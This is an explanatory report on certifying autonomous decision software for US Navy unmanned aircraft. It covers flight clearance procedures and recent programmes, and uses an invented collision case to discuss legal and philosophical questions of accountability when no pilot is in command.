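# Certifying autonomous decision software for military unmanned aircraft: evidence and accountability

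## What a naval flight clearance certifies, and what it leaves to the pilot

A flight clearance, also called safety of flight certification, is the authorisation that a United States Navy or Marine Corps aircraft needs before naval personnel may operate it. Engineers at the Naval Air Systems Command (NAVAIR), which develops, buys and supports naval aircraft, issue the clearance after reviewing evidence that the aircraft can fly safely within stated limits. They assume that a qualified pilot, or a qualified operator for an unmanned aircraft, will be in command. That person is accountable for the aircraft and handles situations nobody planned for.

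When software can choose a landing site or decide when to withdraw from a threat, certifiers must determine whether it may do so without a qualified person either in the loop, approving each choice, or on the loop, watching and able to step in. Costello (2020), in *Certifying an Autonomous System to Complete Tasks Currently Reserved for Qualified Pilots*, reported that the Navy had no approved method for determining this. Donald Costello, then a serving naval officer, wrote the doctoral dissertation at the University of Maryland and worked on it with the officials who issue clearances. He said the main reason was that no autonomous system had matured enough to need a clearance, so officials had felt little pressure to accept the risk.

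### Automation, autonomy and predictability

Verification checks that a system meets its specification, and validation checks that the specified system does what its users need. An autopilot that holds its altitude to within the 20 ft its specification allows passes verification, but it fails validation if crews turn out to need one that follows rising ground.

Costello uses "automation" for functions that carry out predetermined responses, such as holding an altitude or flying the published approach to a runway, and "autonomy" for functions that choose their response to situations nobody individually programmed in advance. The distinction doesn't depend on how much work the machine does. An F/A-18 pilot using the autopilot modes can fly from St. Louis to Phoenix with only a few control inputs, but this is still automation because the pilot chose the route and the designers fixed each response.

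Costello ties the distinction to predictability. He calls behaviour deterministic when known input conditions lead to a known behaviour, much like a set of if-then-else rules, and non-deterministic when certifiers cannot work out the exact behaviour from the input conditions. Computer scientists instead call a program deterministic if it always returns the same output for the same input, and much complex software meets that standard. For example, a program that picks a landing spot from a laser scan of the ground may always pick the same spot when given the same scan. In flight, however, no two scans are identical, because the viewing angle shifts, dust drifts and grass moves. If such small differences can move the choice from one side of the field to the other, a certifier cannot say beforehand where the aircraft will land, even though nothing random happens inside the computer. The program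 is then non-deterministic in the naval sense, and proof that its code is repeatable does not help the certifier much.

Costello argues that officials will have to permit some non-deterministic behaviour because designers cannot anticipate every situation. He would confine it to a clearance envelope, the set of positions, states and conditions within which the aircraft may decide for itself, and have the aircraft revert to predetermined behaviour at the edge. One way to enforce this limit is run-time assurance, in which a trusted monitor switches control to a simpler backup. His argument is strongest for missions in which the aircraft must handle problems without human help. Where a person can take over or the aircraft can abandon the mission, the Navy has so far not needed to permit non-deterministic behaviour.

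### How an aircraft obtains its clearance

The Commander of NAVAIR is the airworthiness authority for the whole Department of the Navy and delegates the daily work to an airworthiness office at Patuxent River, Maryland, called AIR-4.0P in older documents and the Airworthiness and Cybersafe Office in newer ones. The governing instruction is NAVAIRINST 13034.1, and revision G, dated 1 June 2022, appears to be the latest public version (NAVAIR, 2022). Revision G cancelled the process manual for revision F (NAVAIR, 2016), but the manual is still useful for the mechanics of the process. NAVAIR's *AIRWorks* (2023), a briefing on unmanned aircraft, confirms that the delegated authority, expert reviews and interim clearances continued under revision G.

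Officials assess airworthiness and safety of flight. The Department of the Air Force's policy directive *DAFPD62-6* (2025) repeats the Defense Department-wide definition of airworthiness as the ability of an aircraft configuration to safely attain, sustain and complete flight within approved usage limits. Safety of flight also requires that any injury, death or property damage stay within limits that officials have set and accepted. An unmanned aircraft can do poorly on airworthiness and still satisfy safety of flight if restrictions keep it away from people. NAVAIR sorts unmanned aircraft into three categories on this basis.

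| Category | Design standards | Flight over people | Target loss rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Similar to those for manned aircraft | Unrestricted | At most 1 aircraft in 100,000 flight hours |
| 2 | Tailored to the aircraft | Not over densely populated areas | At most 1 in 10,000 flight hours |
| 3 | No accepted standard, or too little data to show compliance | Unpopulated or sparsely populated areas only, and never intentionally over people | More than 1 in 10,000 flight hours, or unknown |

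For category 3, officials assume that a mishap will happen and set the limits accordingly. The scheme concerns the chance that an aircraft will crash and who may be underneath, so a reliable aircraft that flew safely to the wrong place could still be rated well.

Under the 2016 manual, the project team starts by negotiating a written plan with the technical area experts that describes the engineering data the experts need. A technical area expert is the official who reviews the evidence in one field, such as software or flight controls, and approves that part of the clearance. The certification evidence, which the Navy also calls artifacts, can be anything from a specialist's opinion to a detailed engineering analysis or a large body of test data. Costello and the airworthiness office worked out who would review a clearance for software to land a large helicopter in an unprepared landing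 zone, and arrived at eight reviewers. Two would cover flight controls and handling, two the avionics, and one each the software, the safety of the whole system and the way people work with it. The eighth was the class desk, the programme's lead systems engineer. None of these fields covers whether a pilot's decisions are sound, which the Navy deals with elsewhere.

The first clearance comes before the first flight. Under the 2016 rules, a helicopter needs one before its rotors turn, and an unmanned aeroplane that an operator can taxi needs one before it taxis even slowly. At this stage NAVAIR issues an interim flight clearance, which is valid until a set date or condition and only for the configuration and limits that it names. It takes the form of a seven-paragraph naval message, covering:

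- the aircraft and the subject of the clearance;
- the configuration that the experts assessed;
- the limits;
- procedures, warnings, cautions and notes;
- the expiry date;
- points of contact;
- other remarks.

The steps in NAVAIR's briefing add up to about six to nine weeks for unmanned aircraft that no NAVAIR programme office manages, most of which are small.

Flight testing then runs in two stages. Developmental test checks the aircraft against its specification under controlled conditions, with graduates of military test pilot schools flying it. Costello's example is a requirement to reach Mach 1.4 at 10,000 ft in a level acceleration, which states both the condition and how to achieve it. Operational test checks whether the aircraft can do its mission in realistic conditions, with fleet pilots who typically have about seven years of service. A requirement might be to join several other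 aircraft in a strike on a remote target in a contested area. Broadly, developmental test verifies the aircraft and operational test validates it, and an aircraft can pass the first and then fail the second.

When testing is complete, the programme moves the approved limits into a permanent flight clearance. For most aircraft this is the operating manual, which the Navy calls NATOPS (Naval Air Training and Operating Procedures Standardization), together with a companion volume on weapons and mission systems. The manual contains the procedures, limitations and training requirements that a crew needs to operate the aircraft safely. A later change to the aircraft, including its software, can require a new or revised clearance.

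So the Navy's lasting statement that an aircraft is safe consists largely of instructions to a trained reader. The interim message works in the same way. According to NAVAIR's briefing, the warnings, cautions and notes inform the operator of the risk that remains, so that the operator can decide what to do about it. (Officials whose rank depends on the size of that risk must have accepted it first.)

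NAVAIR also stated in 2016 that a clearance does not authorise anyone to operate the aircraft, does not authorise aircrews or operators, and does not guarantee that the aircraft will perform its intended function. Costello describes the clearance more generously, as a certification that a qualified pilot can safely complete the aircraft's mission. These descriptions can both be true because the Navy expects the pilot to notice when a function works badly and do something else.

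### How the Navy qualifies a pilot

NAVAIR's engineers have no part in qualifying pilots, which the Navy does through a separate chain of command under the Chief of Naval Air Training and the Commander, Naval Air Forces.

Costello and Xu, in *Generating Certification Evidence for Autonomous Aerial Vehicles Decision-Making*, describe the path to becoming a helicopter aircraft commander, the pilot who takes charge of a naval helicopter. (Huan Xu supervised Costello's dissertation.) A new pilot joins a fleet squadron for about 36 months. In that time the pilot must:

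- qualify as second pilot;
- complete a training syllabus and log the required flight experience in the aircraft type;
- pass an oral board, at which the squadron's leaders test the candidate's judgment under pressure;
- earn the commanding officer's trust.

The syllabus includes 17 events, totalling 36 flight hours, that train pilots to land in unprepared zones.

Pilots of single-seat jets qualify by a different route. They may sign for an aircraft fairly early, but the Navy considers them fully qualified only when they can lead a section of two aircraft. They normally reach this point within two and a half years of joining a squadron. A pilot who takes longer may have to go before a board that reviews their flight status.

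The flight hours and check flights show that a candidate can follow procedures. The commanding officer has to judge how the candidate will behave in off-nominal conditions, meaning those outside the plan, where a wrong decision could destroy the aircraft, kill people or cause an international incident. Costello calls this openly subjective judgment a trust process, in contrast to the engineering-based process that clears the aircraft. The officer has watched the candidate for months, heard them explain their decisions and seen them recover from mistakes, and extrapolates from a few dozen flights to situations that neither of them has faced. People often make such judgments about one another, with some success. Nobody has comparable experience in judging how software that did well in 17 landings will do in the eighteenth, when the field is different.

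The trust process can also fail. Costello and Xu note that in the 15 years before they wrote, several fatal mishaps occurred when naval aviators' decisions led to failed landings in such places. If software must perform as a qualified pilot would, it must therefore match a fallible standard that the Navy has never written down in full.

The same principle applies to unmanned aircraft. A local commander appoints each naval operator in writing, after training at one of four levels. According to NAVAIR, the third level meets or exceeds the knowledge that the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), the civil regulator, requires for a private pilot's licence, and the fourth corresponds to a commercial licence with an instrument rating.

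### How automation passes today

Naval jets can already land on aircraft carriers by themselves. Costello describes the Precision Approach Landing System, which the Navy has installed on all its carriers and large amphibious assault ships. It lets a pilot couple the aircraft to the ship and touch down without moving the controls.

The Navy recertifies this system every 24 months on a carrier and every 46 months on an amphibious ship. This is unusual, because hardware and software on board an aircraft need certification only when they are new or modified. The Navy also performs a full certification after a ship's overhaul, an equipment move or upgrade, or the arrival of a new aircraft type. A full certification takes several weeks in port and more than a week at sea, with an expected 30 to 40 flight hours. The governing test plan was 127 pages long in December 2017.

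The main measure is where the aircraft's hook touches the deck. A Nimitz-class carrier has four arresting wires about 50 ft apart, and the ideal point lies halfway between the second and the third. To pass, the test team must show, with a 95% confidence interval, that the mean touchdown point is within 15 ft of that target. The usual formula for such an interval is

mean ± t × s / √n

where s is the standard deviation of the measured touchdown points, n is the number of landings and t is a factor close to 2. Suppose, with invented figures, that 30 landings scatter with a standard deviation of 30 ft. The interval then reaches about 11 ft to either side of the measured mean, and for the whole interval to fit within 15 ft, the measured mean must lie within about 4 ft of the target. More landings, or less scatter, would leave more room.

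The criterion applies to the average touchdown point and is a poor guide to any single landing. With the same invented scatter, the aircraft would touch down 60 ft or more from the mean in about one landing in twenty, which is more than the gap between two wires. A pilot therefore guards the controls throughout the approach and takes over at any real or apparent malfunction. Except in extreme circumstances, only pilots who have completed at least one six-month deployment may use the automatic mode, because a newcomer might not recognise an unsafe approach. The safety case therefore includes the pilot's experience as well as the statistics.

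Costello suggests that this certification might serve as a model for autonomy. It could for tasks with a measurable right answer, but no numerical rule can determine the correct outcome of a judgment task, such as choosing where to land in an unfamiliar field. The test team would have no fixed point on the ground from which to measure the error.

On 10 July 2013 the X-47B, a jet-powered unmanned demonstrator that Northrop Grumman built for the Navy, became the first large fixed-wing drone to land on an aircraft carrier. Much of the technical record is proprietary, so Costello reconstructed the certification from interviews with members of the flight test team. The team had kept the aircraft's behaviour deterministic and hard-coded every emergency procedure for a hardware or software failure. A human was always in the loop or able to override the onboard computer. If the aircraft lost its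 link to the controllers, it would either fly a preplanned approach to one of three selected airports, through airspace already cleared for the purpose, or ditch in the ocean.

On those terms the Navy and the FAA gave it a limited certification for the demonstration. The option of ditching made certification much easier. A programme can accept the loss of an experimental aircraft with nobody in it, but a helicopter full of Marines needs a safer response to a lost link than ditching.

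The Navy applied similar logic to an aircraft in service, the MQ-8 Fire Scout, an unmanned helicopter. As Costello and Xu described it in 2020, NAVAIR had cleared the MQ-8 to fly without a qualified helicopter aircraft commander, but an air vehicle operator remained responsible for its safe operation. Before the flight, the operator programs the parts of the mission that the aircraft will fly without further input. If the link fails, the aircraft flies a preplanned route to a preplanned point and lands there. It does not evaluate the landing point, so the operator has to determine during planning whether the ground is suitable and will still be clear when the aircraft arrives. Following a fixed plan makes the aircraft's behavior predictable to certifiers, but it also means the aircraft cannot respond to a vehicle parked at the landing point.

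### The MQ-25A and the state of fielding

The Navy's newest case is the MQ-25A Stingray, an aerial refueling tanker that Boeing is building. It will be the service's first operational carrier-based unmanned aircraft. A Boeing-owned demonstrator, the T1, first flew in September 2019 and refueled a Super Hornet fighter in June 2021. The MQ-25A made its first flight, of about two hours, on 25 April 2026 from MidAmerica Airport in Illinois. Navy and Boeing air vehicle pilots controlled it from a ground station and tested its basic flight controls, engine performance and handling, according to the Navy's release, *MQ-25A Stingray achieves successful first flight, advancing future of naval aviation* (DVIDS, 2026).

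Boeing's account has a different emphasis. According to the Czech news site Centrum.cz's *Stíhačka tankuje stíhačku. MQ-25A má tuhle výpomoc převzít*, Boeing said the aircraft taxied, took off, flew its plan and landed autonomously while the operators sent commands and monitored it. The two accounts are compatible. The operators had set the route and waypoints beforehand and could change or abort the mission, according to the Vietnamese news site Báo Mới's *UAV MQ-25 Mỹ không có phi công*. By the naval definitions this is automation, however much of the flying the software did, and the flight did not require anyone to certify a judgment task.

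Satam (2026), in *U.S. Navy’s MQ-25A Stingray Unmanned Tanker Completes Second Test Flight*, reported in July that a second flight had taken place, ahead of work to widen the flight envelope and validate the autonomous flight control code. In an October sea trial, the carrier USS Ronald Reagan controlled an MQ-25A more than 2,100 miles away, according to Seapower Magazine's *MQ-25A Remotely Controlled By At-Sea Aircraft Carrier Control Station* (2026). Singsit (2026), in *US Navy remotely controls MQ-25A from carrier via satellite*, reported that the connection ran by satellite. The result is useful to the Navy because it extends the distance at which a qualified person can stay in command, but it does not answer the certifier's question.

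In April the Navy planned to ferry the MQ-25 to Patuxent River later in 2026. Trials there will cover a precision landing system and operations in carrier-controlled airspace, a Boeing spokesperson said in Shephard's *US Navy’s MQ-25 Stingray approaches carrier-integration tests*. Boeing and the Navy are also preparing to send the aircraft to a carrier for the first time, according to Aviation Week's *Boeing, U.S. Navy Look To Future Of MQ-25 As Carrier Tests Loom*. Báo Mới's *UAV MQ-25 Mỹ đối mặt những thách thức nào* reports that the programme passed Milestone C, which permits low-rate production, on 19 May 2026, and that the first production contract followed in September. The contract covers three aircraft, with deliveries planned from 2029.

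## Who answers for an error when no pilot is in command

When a naval aircraft crashes today, the Navy can start with the pilot or operator who was in command, whose judgment a commanding officer had vouched for. Software that chooses its own course upsets this arrangement, and Costello asked who is responsible if something unexpected happens. The answer depends on what "responsible" means, because deserving blame and owing reparation do not always go together. For example, a government can owe reparation when none of its officials did anything wrong.

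An invented case helps to keep these meanings apart. In peacetime, an unarmed naval surveillance aircraft is flying 15 nautical miles off a foreign coast. A state's airspace extends over its territorial sea, up to 12 nautical miles out, so the aircraft is 3 miles outside it. The software may choose its own route around weather and other traffic. When a coastguard plane approaches, the software misjudges the plane's course, turns towards the coast to avoid it, enters foreign airspace and hits it. The four people on board the coastguard plane die. No component has failed, and the software is the version that NAVAIR cleared. An operator on a ship, who is watching four such aircraft at once, receives an alert 12 seconds before the collision. (DoD Directive 3000.09, the American policy on autonomy in weapon systems, would not apply to an unarmed aircraft.)

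### What each candidate controlled and knew

| Candidate | What they controlled | What they knew |
|---|---|---|
| Operator | The mission plan, and an override that works only if there is time to use it | That the aircraft was close to the border, but nothing about the turn until the alert |
| Commanding officer | Whether to fly this mission, how near the coast, and with how many aircraft per operator | The limits and warnings in the clearance, and the unit's own experience with the aircraft |
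| Certifier | The limits in the clearance and the evidence required for it | The test results, and the gaps in them that the technical area experts reported |
| Programme manager | The requirements, the budget and the schedule | Where lack of time or money had cut testing short |
| Contractor | The design, the code and any data used to train the software | More than anyone else about how the software behaves and fails |
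| State | Whether to operate such aircraft near other countries at all | Whatever its officials knew between them |

None of the people in the table chose the turn, but several could have prevented the collision without being able to predict it. The commanding officer could have kept the aircraft 30 miles from the coast, the certifier could have made that distance a limit, and the programme manager could have paid for more tests against crossing traffic.

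*The Accountability Surface of Militaries Using Automated Technologies* (2024), a policy brief from the Centre for International Governance Innovation, defines the "accountability surface" as the degree to which the people involved in a use of force can answer for undue harm. Every person, decision and technology involved is a point where accountability may apply or fail. The brief is about force, but responsibility for a flight clearance is spread across people and decisions in the same way. Adding signatures may therefore not help, because ten officials who each controlled a small part of the outcome may be unable to give the families a better explanation.

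### Blame, discipline, liability and state responsibility

Moral blame depends on what a person could have foreseen and avoided. Suppose earlier flights had produced odd turns near other traffic, and the commanding officer had read the reports and flown at 15 miles anyway. Most people would blame the officer. They would find that much harder if the aircraft had flown 2,000 hours without a doubtful turn.

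United States Navy Regulations make a commanding officer's responsibility for the command absolute, and delegating a task does not reduce it. But to convict someone of dereliction of duty under the Uniform Code of Military Justice, a court-martial must find that the person knew or should have known of a duty and failed in it, at least through negligence or culpable inefficiency. The code also makes it an offence to hazard an aircraft wilfully or negligently. Superiors can relieve a commanding officer without proving fault if they lose confidence in the officer, so an error that nobody could have foreseen can end a career. A certifier who is a civilian engineer would normally face a personnel procedure instead of a court-martial. The Navy has no disciplinary power over the contractor's programmers.

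Civil liability is meant to compensate people, in this case the families of the four crew members. The Federal Tort Claims Act lets people sue the United States for the negligence of its employees, but it excludes claims that arise in a foreign country. People could once sue the officers personally. Justice Clarence Thomas, writing for the majority in the U.S. Supreme Court's *Hencely v. Fluor Corp* (2026), recalled the case of Captain Little, who seized a Danish ship on orders from the Secretary of the Navy during the Quasi-War with France. The Court ruled in 1804 that the orders went beyond the President's authority under the statute. Little had to pay damages to the ship's owner even though he had acted "with pure intention".

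In 1988 Congress largely ended suits against individual federal employees with the Westfall Act, which makes the United States the defendant in place of an employee who was acting within the scope of the job. In *United States v. Smith* (1991) the Supreme Court held that the employee stays immune even when the claimant cannot recover from the government. The armed forces can pay limited sums to foreign residents under the Foreign Claims Act without a lawsuit. If victims' families sued in an American court, though, their most promising defendant would be the contractor.

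State responsibility is a matter between governments. The International Law Commission, a United Nations body of legal experts, set out the rules in its 2001 Articles on Responsibility of States for Internationally Wrongful Acts. The Articles are not a treaty, but courts and governments treat much of them as customary law. A state is responsible when conduct attributable to it breaches one of its international obligations. The Navy is an organ of the state, so its conduct counts as the state's, even if an officer exceeded orders. The obligation here comes from the 1944 Chicago Convention, which bars military aircraft from flying over another state's territory without permission.

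The Articles do not generally require fault. Whether intent or negligence matters depends on the obligation, and the overflight rule mentions neither. The United States could therefore be responsible for the intrusion even if every official had acted carefully. It would owe full reparation, which can include compensation and a formal apology, and might have to give assurances that the intrusion would not happen again.

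One possible defence is force majeure, an irresistible force or unforeseen event beyond the state's control that makes it materially impossible to comply. The standard example is a storm that blows an aircraft across a border. The defence fails if the state caused the situation or assumed the risk of it. A government that cleared software knowing that nobody could predict its exact behaviour would probably struggle to call the turn unforeseen, and its own certification file would be the best evidence of what it knew.

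State responsibility thus lets the other government hold the state to account. It doesn't determine whether any individual should answer for the error, which philosophers dispute.

### The responsibility-gap argument

Matthias (2004), in *The responsibility gap*, gave the problem its name. The argument runs in five steps:

1. It is just to hold people responsible for an outcome only if they had control over it, meaning that they knew the relevant facts and could choose freely among suitable alternatives.
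2. With an ordinary machine, the operating manual transfers control from the maker to the operator, because it describes what the machine will do. The operator answers for the consequences when the machine behaves as specified, and the maker answers when it doesn't.
3. A machine that learns while it operates changes the rules by which it acts, so neither the maker nor the operator can predict what it will do.
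4. In many cases nobody can supervise the machine either, because it has more information than a person or acts too fast.
5. There are therefore actions of such machines over which nobody has enough control to answer for them justly.

Matthias adds that society will not give these machines up, since simpler ones cannot do the same work. He also accepts that some accidents have always been nobody's fault. If a technician on Earth steers a Mars vehicle through a sandstorm, with a 20-minute signal delay, and the vehicle falls into a hole, nobody is responsible and society bears the cost. He worries that learning machines will make such cases common.

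The third step is the weakest when applied to naval aircraft. A change to an aircraft's software can require a new clearance, so the Navy would probably freeze the version it cleared, which would prevent the software from learning unsafe behavior in flight. But as Matthias points out, engineers can find out what a trained neural network has learned only by feeding it test inputs and watching the outputs. They may therefore still have missed the kind of encounter that killed the coastguard crew.

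Matthias would not accept a low accident rate as an answer either. In his example, 97% of a fleet of lifts run within 1% of their best performance. Any one of them could still make an error, so he thinks the figure is useless for deciding who is responsible. NAVAIR's target of at most one aircraft lost in 100,000 flight hours is open to the same objection, but it does show what somebody agreed to. Matthias himself allows that a maker might be responsible for selling a product without warning of its dangers in the manual. On that view, what each party told the others before the flight matters as much as what it could predict.

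Robert Sparrow, another philosopher, turned the problem into an argument against using autonomous weapons. Sparrow (2007), in *Killer Robots*, starts from the premise that a war is just only if someone can justly be held responsible for the deaths in it. He calls this a minimal form of respect for the enemy, and says that grieving relatives are entitled to know who was responsible and why. He then goes through the candidates:

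- The programmers are responsible if they were negligent. If they disclosed that the machine might attack the wrong target, responsibility passes to those who deploy it. If the machine really makes its own choices, the programmers no longer control the results, much as parents do not control grown-up children.
- The commanding officer accepts a risk by sending the machine into action, as with artillery shells that may land off target. But the more the machine chooses for itself, the less fair it is to hold the officer responsible for its choices.
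- The machine could be responsible only if people could punish it. Punishment involves suffering, and Sparrow sees no prospect of a machine that suffers in a way people would take seriously.

If none of the three can fairly be held responsible, the premise fails and using the weapon is unethical. Sparrow compares the machines to child soldiers, who are too independent for their commanders to control but too immature to be held responsible for what they do.

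In Sparrow's main example, an aircraft deliberately bombs soldiers who are trying to surrender, with no targeting error and for reasons of its own. The surveillance aircraft in the invented collision has no reasons of its own in that sense. It misjudged a course, which is closer to a shell landing off target, and Sparrow grants that the officer who orders the fire is responsible for that. He also grants that existing autonomous weapons raise no new problem of this kind. His argument therefore supports a responsibility gap in the invented case less than its reputation suggests.

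Sparrow also describes a fighter pilot who relies on a computer to sort radar returns into friend and foe, and asks whether the pilot is still responsible if the computer is wrong. That question does apply to the ship's operator, who relies on software in the same way. The software that misjudged the coastguard plane's course may also decide when to raise the alert, which would explain why the alert came so late.

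### Replies to the argument

Some critics look to command responsibility. As a legal doctrine, it makes a commander criminally liable for subordinates' war crimes if the commander knew or should have known of them and failed to take reasonable steps to prevent or punish them. It would not cover the collision, because a mistaken turn in peacetime is not a war crime and software is not a subordinate who can commit one.

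The chain of command may still help to assign responsibility in a looser sense. Schulzke, in *Autonomous weapons and distributed responsibility*, argues against Sparrow that the military hierarchy already provides a way to divide responsibility for what autonomous weapons do. Himmelreich (2019) rejects the premise that commanders have too little control to be responsible for the harm. The invented case shows why this is plausible. The commanding officer could not have predicted the turn, but an order to stay 30 miles out would have made a turn of that size harmless. People often answer for outcomes they controlled only this roughly, as when an employer sends an inexperienced driver out on an icy road.

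This reply works only if the officer knew enough to see that 15 miles was too close. If the clearance described the software as reliable around traffic, the officer had no particular reason to stay further out, and we must ask again whether the certifier or the contractor should answer for the error.

Commanders can also be responsible for declining to use the software. DKI APCSS's *Responsibility in Machine Age Warfare* (2026), from a Defense Department institute in Hawaii, argues that a commander who knowingly picks a slower or less discriminating human process when a more precise AI option is available accepts foreseeable and avoidable harm. If crewed patrol planes collided more often than the unmanned aircraft, keeping the crewed planes would also need justification. The comparison requires evidence that the software is better, and the institute describes its AI options as "less proven".

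The international lawyer Kevin Jon Heller notes that when a soldier kills civilians by an honest mistake, the law treats it as an accident and holds nobody criminally responsible. He concludes that the accountability gap left by autonomous weapons matters only if it is larger than the one left by human soldiers. *Countering the Humans vs AWS Narrative and the Inevitable Accountability Gaps* (2025), a reply to Heller, argues that the existing gap is wider than he describes but not inevitable. It also questions whether anyone can compare the human and machine gaps cleanly.

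Heller's comparison with crewed aircraft is useful to a certifier but incomplete. If a pilot made the same mistake as the software, there might also be nobody to prosecute, but the Navy could question the pilot and withdraw the qualification if the answers were poor. Every aircraft in an autonomous fleet runs the same software, so the mistake can recur in all of them until somebody finds the cause.

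*No Such Thing as Killer Robots* goes further than Heller and contends that Sparrow's argument is flawed and that autonomous weapons are not morally problematic in principle. Matthias, however, told The Irish Times (2023) that the responsibility gap still had no accepted solution, and that society now faced a wider "responsibility crisis" as it adopted more AI that works in unpredictable ways.

A more practical proposal is to have someone accept responsibility beforehand, which Champagne and Tonkens (2013), in *Bridging the Responsibility Gap in Automated Warfare*, call "blank check" responsibility. A person of sufficiently high military or political standing would publicly agree to answer for whatever the machines do, even with no other causal link to their actions, in exchange for the prestige of the office. Champagne and Tonkens admit that blaming someone without a causal link resembles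 scapegoating, and they rely on informed consent to make it fair. They do not endorse using the weapons.

Command at sea already works somewhat like this, since officers who take command know they may lose it through someone else's mistake. But consent is informed only if the person understands what the software may do, and a senior officer is likely to understand it less well than anyone at the contractor. The officer's resignation might also close the matter while the people who could have prevented the collision carried on as before. A more modest version would have the officer accept a duty to explain the decision and put things right, but not agree to be punished for it. The coastguard crew's relatives might value that more than a resignation.

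### The operator as a moral crumple zone

The most likely outcome may be that none of these arguments settles the question and the operator takes the blame. The anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish described this pattern in *Moral Crumple Zones* (2019). A car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a crash to protect the people inside. In a moral crumple zone, a human with little control over an automated system absorbs the blame for its failure, which protects the reputation of the system and its builders. Elish was describing how people tend to assign blame after accidents, not recommending it.

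The operator of the surveillance aircraft fits the description well. The operator had 12 seconds to notice which of four aircraft was in trouble, work out what was happening and send a command over a link with a delay. A brief summary that left this out would make the events look like human error, because an override existed, the alert came and the operator did not act.

A fatal car crash in Florida is a useful test of the idea because the facts are less one-sided. On 7 May 2016, near Williston, a Tesla Model S drove into the side of a lorry crossing the road, killing the Tesla's driver, Joshua Brown. The car's Autopilot was controlling its steering and speed, but neither the car nor Brown braked. Tesla told drivers to keep their hands on the wheel and stay attentive, and Costello notes that drivers may legally use this mode only if they stay at the controls, ready to take over at all times.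 The US National Highway Traffic Safety Administration closed its investigation in January 2017 without finding a defect. It estimated that the lorry would have been visible for at least seven seconds before the crash.

Formally, then, Brown remained responsible for the car. The National Transportation Safety Board, which investigates accidents but does not regulate carmakers, found in 2017 that the lorry driver had failed to give way and that Brown had been inattentive because he relied too much on the automation. It also found that Tesla's design had contributed by letting him disengage from driving for long periods. In 37 minutes with Autopilot on, the car had detected his hands on the wheel for a total of 25 seconds.

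Elish's idea therefore only partly fits the crash. Brown had a brake pedal and a clear view of the road, and an attentive driver could probably have stopped. Yet the company had assigned him to watch a system that rarely required intervention, a task people do badly. The naval operator had five seconds more than Brown but much less control. A rule that "the operator remains responsible" treats both alike. To judge whether the rule is fair, a certifier would need to know how often typical operators with a typical workload intervene successfully in the time available.

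### When government approval protects the maker

The families would probably sue the contractor, but the U.S. Supreme Court's decision in *Boyle v. United Technologies Corp.* (1988) gives military contractors partial protection from such suits. A Marine helicopter crashed in the water during a training exercise, and the co-pilot, David Boyle, survived the impact but drowned because he could not get out. His father sued the manufacturer under state law because the escape hatch opened outwards, against the pressure of the water, as the government's contract required.

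The Federal Tort Claims Act keeps the government immune from suits over its officials' discretionary choices, and the Court regarded the choice of a helicopter design as one of these. If people could sue the manufacturer over the same choice, contractors would raise their prices to cover the risk and the government would pay in the end. The Court therefore held that federal law displaces a state-law claim about the design of military equipment if:

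1. the United States approved reasonably precise specifications;
2. the equipment conformed to them;
3. the supplier warned the United States about dangers that the supplier knew of and the United States did not.

The first two conditions establish that a government official, and not just the contractor, considered the feature in dispute. The warning condition is there because a contractor could otherwise gain by keeping quiet about a danger.

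Government approval of a precise specification shields the maker from liability because the disputed choice is then the government's. The maker can still be held liable where the government made no such choice. In the Court's example, the government orders an air conditioner and specifies only its cooling capacity. The manufacturer can meet the contract and still include whatever safety feature state law requires, so the two do not conflict. The defence would also generally fail if the equipment was a stock model or if the specifications did not address the defect.

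In *Hencely* the U.S. Supreme Court voted six to three against extending this protection. A Taliban operative employed through the contractor Fluor had set off a suicide bomb at an American base in Afghanistan in 2016, and an injured soldier sued Fluor for failing to supervise him. Lower courts dismissed the suit because it arose from combat activities. The majority disagreed because the military had neither ordered nor authorised Fluor's conduct, and the Army's own investigation had found that Fluor broke its instructions. *Hencely* concerned services, not equipment, so the three conditions stand. But the majority read *Boyle* narrowly, as protecting a contractor only when the government directed the very thing the plaintiff is suing over.

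Justice Samuel Alito objected in dissent that such suits put military decisions before civilian juries, because the contractor will try to blame the military. A suit over the collision would do the same, because the contractor would ask why the Navy flew 15 miles from a foreign coast. Bloomberg Law's *Battlefield Contractors Confront Risks After High Court Ruling* (2026) reported that defence contractors were likely to reconsider how they approach risk and price contracts.

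For the surveillance aircraft, much depends on how the Navy wrote the requirement for avoiding traffic:

- **A fixed rule.** The specification requires the aircraft to turn towards the coast whenever traffic approaches from seaward. If the software did exactly that, and the contractor had passed on what it knew of the dangers, the defence looks strong.
- **A required result.** The specification requires the aircraft to avoid collisions and stay out of foreign airspace, and leaves the method to the contractor. This resembles the air conditioner, and the collision is itself evidence that the aircraft did not conform.
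- **A required success rate.** The specification requires the aircraft to keep clear of traffic in 999 of 1,000 simulated encounters. The software can meet this standard and still hit the coastguard plane. The Navy approved the rate, but it is doubtful that anyone in government considered this particular turn.

Software with learned behaviour will mostly fall under the last two descriptions, since developers usually train software because nobody can write the rules down. A contractor might reply that the government approved everything in the software because NAVAIR reviewed and cleared the exact version that flew. This argument seems weak under the reasoning in *Boyle*, because an official who approves a file of several million numerical weights has not considered, for example, how the aircraft will turn when a coastguard plane approaches from the left.

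The warning condition covers only dangers that the supplier knew about, and a supplier learns about the dangers of its software largely by testing it. A contractor that ran fewer simulations would therefore have less to disclose. The Navy can counter this by writing the tests into the contract and requiring the full results.

When the defence succeeds, liability does not pass to the government. The exception for claims that arise in a foreign country still applies, and the officers are still immune. The coastguard crew's families could lose their suit against the contractor because the Navy made the decision, and still be unable to sue the Navy. Their own government would have to press the claim for them under the rules of state responsibility.

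### What a certifier would have to write down

Each philosophical position and each body of law implies that the record should contain a particular entry before the aircraft flies, although none of the philosophers was writing for flight certifiers.

| Position | What the record would need | For the surveillance aircraft |
|---|---|---|
| Matthias | The situations in which nobody can predict or supervise the software, and whether the clearance forbids them or the state will bear the loss | Crossing traffic within reach of a border |
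| Sparrow | A named person who can fairly answer for a death, with reasons; otherwise no clearance | The commanding officer, if the record shows that the software's errors are as foreseeable as a stray shell |
| Schulzke and Himmelreich | The decisions that each level of command keeps, and the information it receives for making them | Who sets the distance from the coast, and what that person knows about the software's errors |
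| Champagne and Tonkens | A senior person's signed consent, with a statement of the risks in terms that person understands | An admiral's acceptance that the aircraft may enter foreign airspace by mistake |
| Heller | The human record on the same task | Intrusions and collisions per flight hour for crewed patrol planes |
| Elish | Evidence that the operator can intervene in time; otherwise a statement that the operator does not answer for the error | Results of trials with four aircraft and a 12-second alert |
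| *Boyle* | Which behaviours the government specified, which the contractor chose, and every warning that the contractor gave | The origin of the rule for turning away from traffic |
| State responsibility | The international obligations that the aircraft could breach, and the data it must save to explain a breach | Position, sensor data and the software's reasons for the turn |

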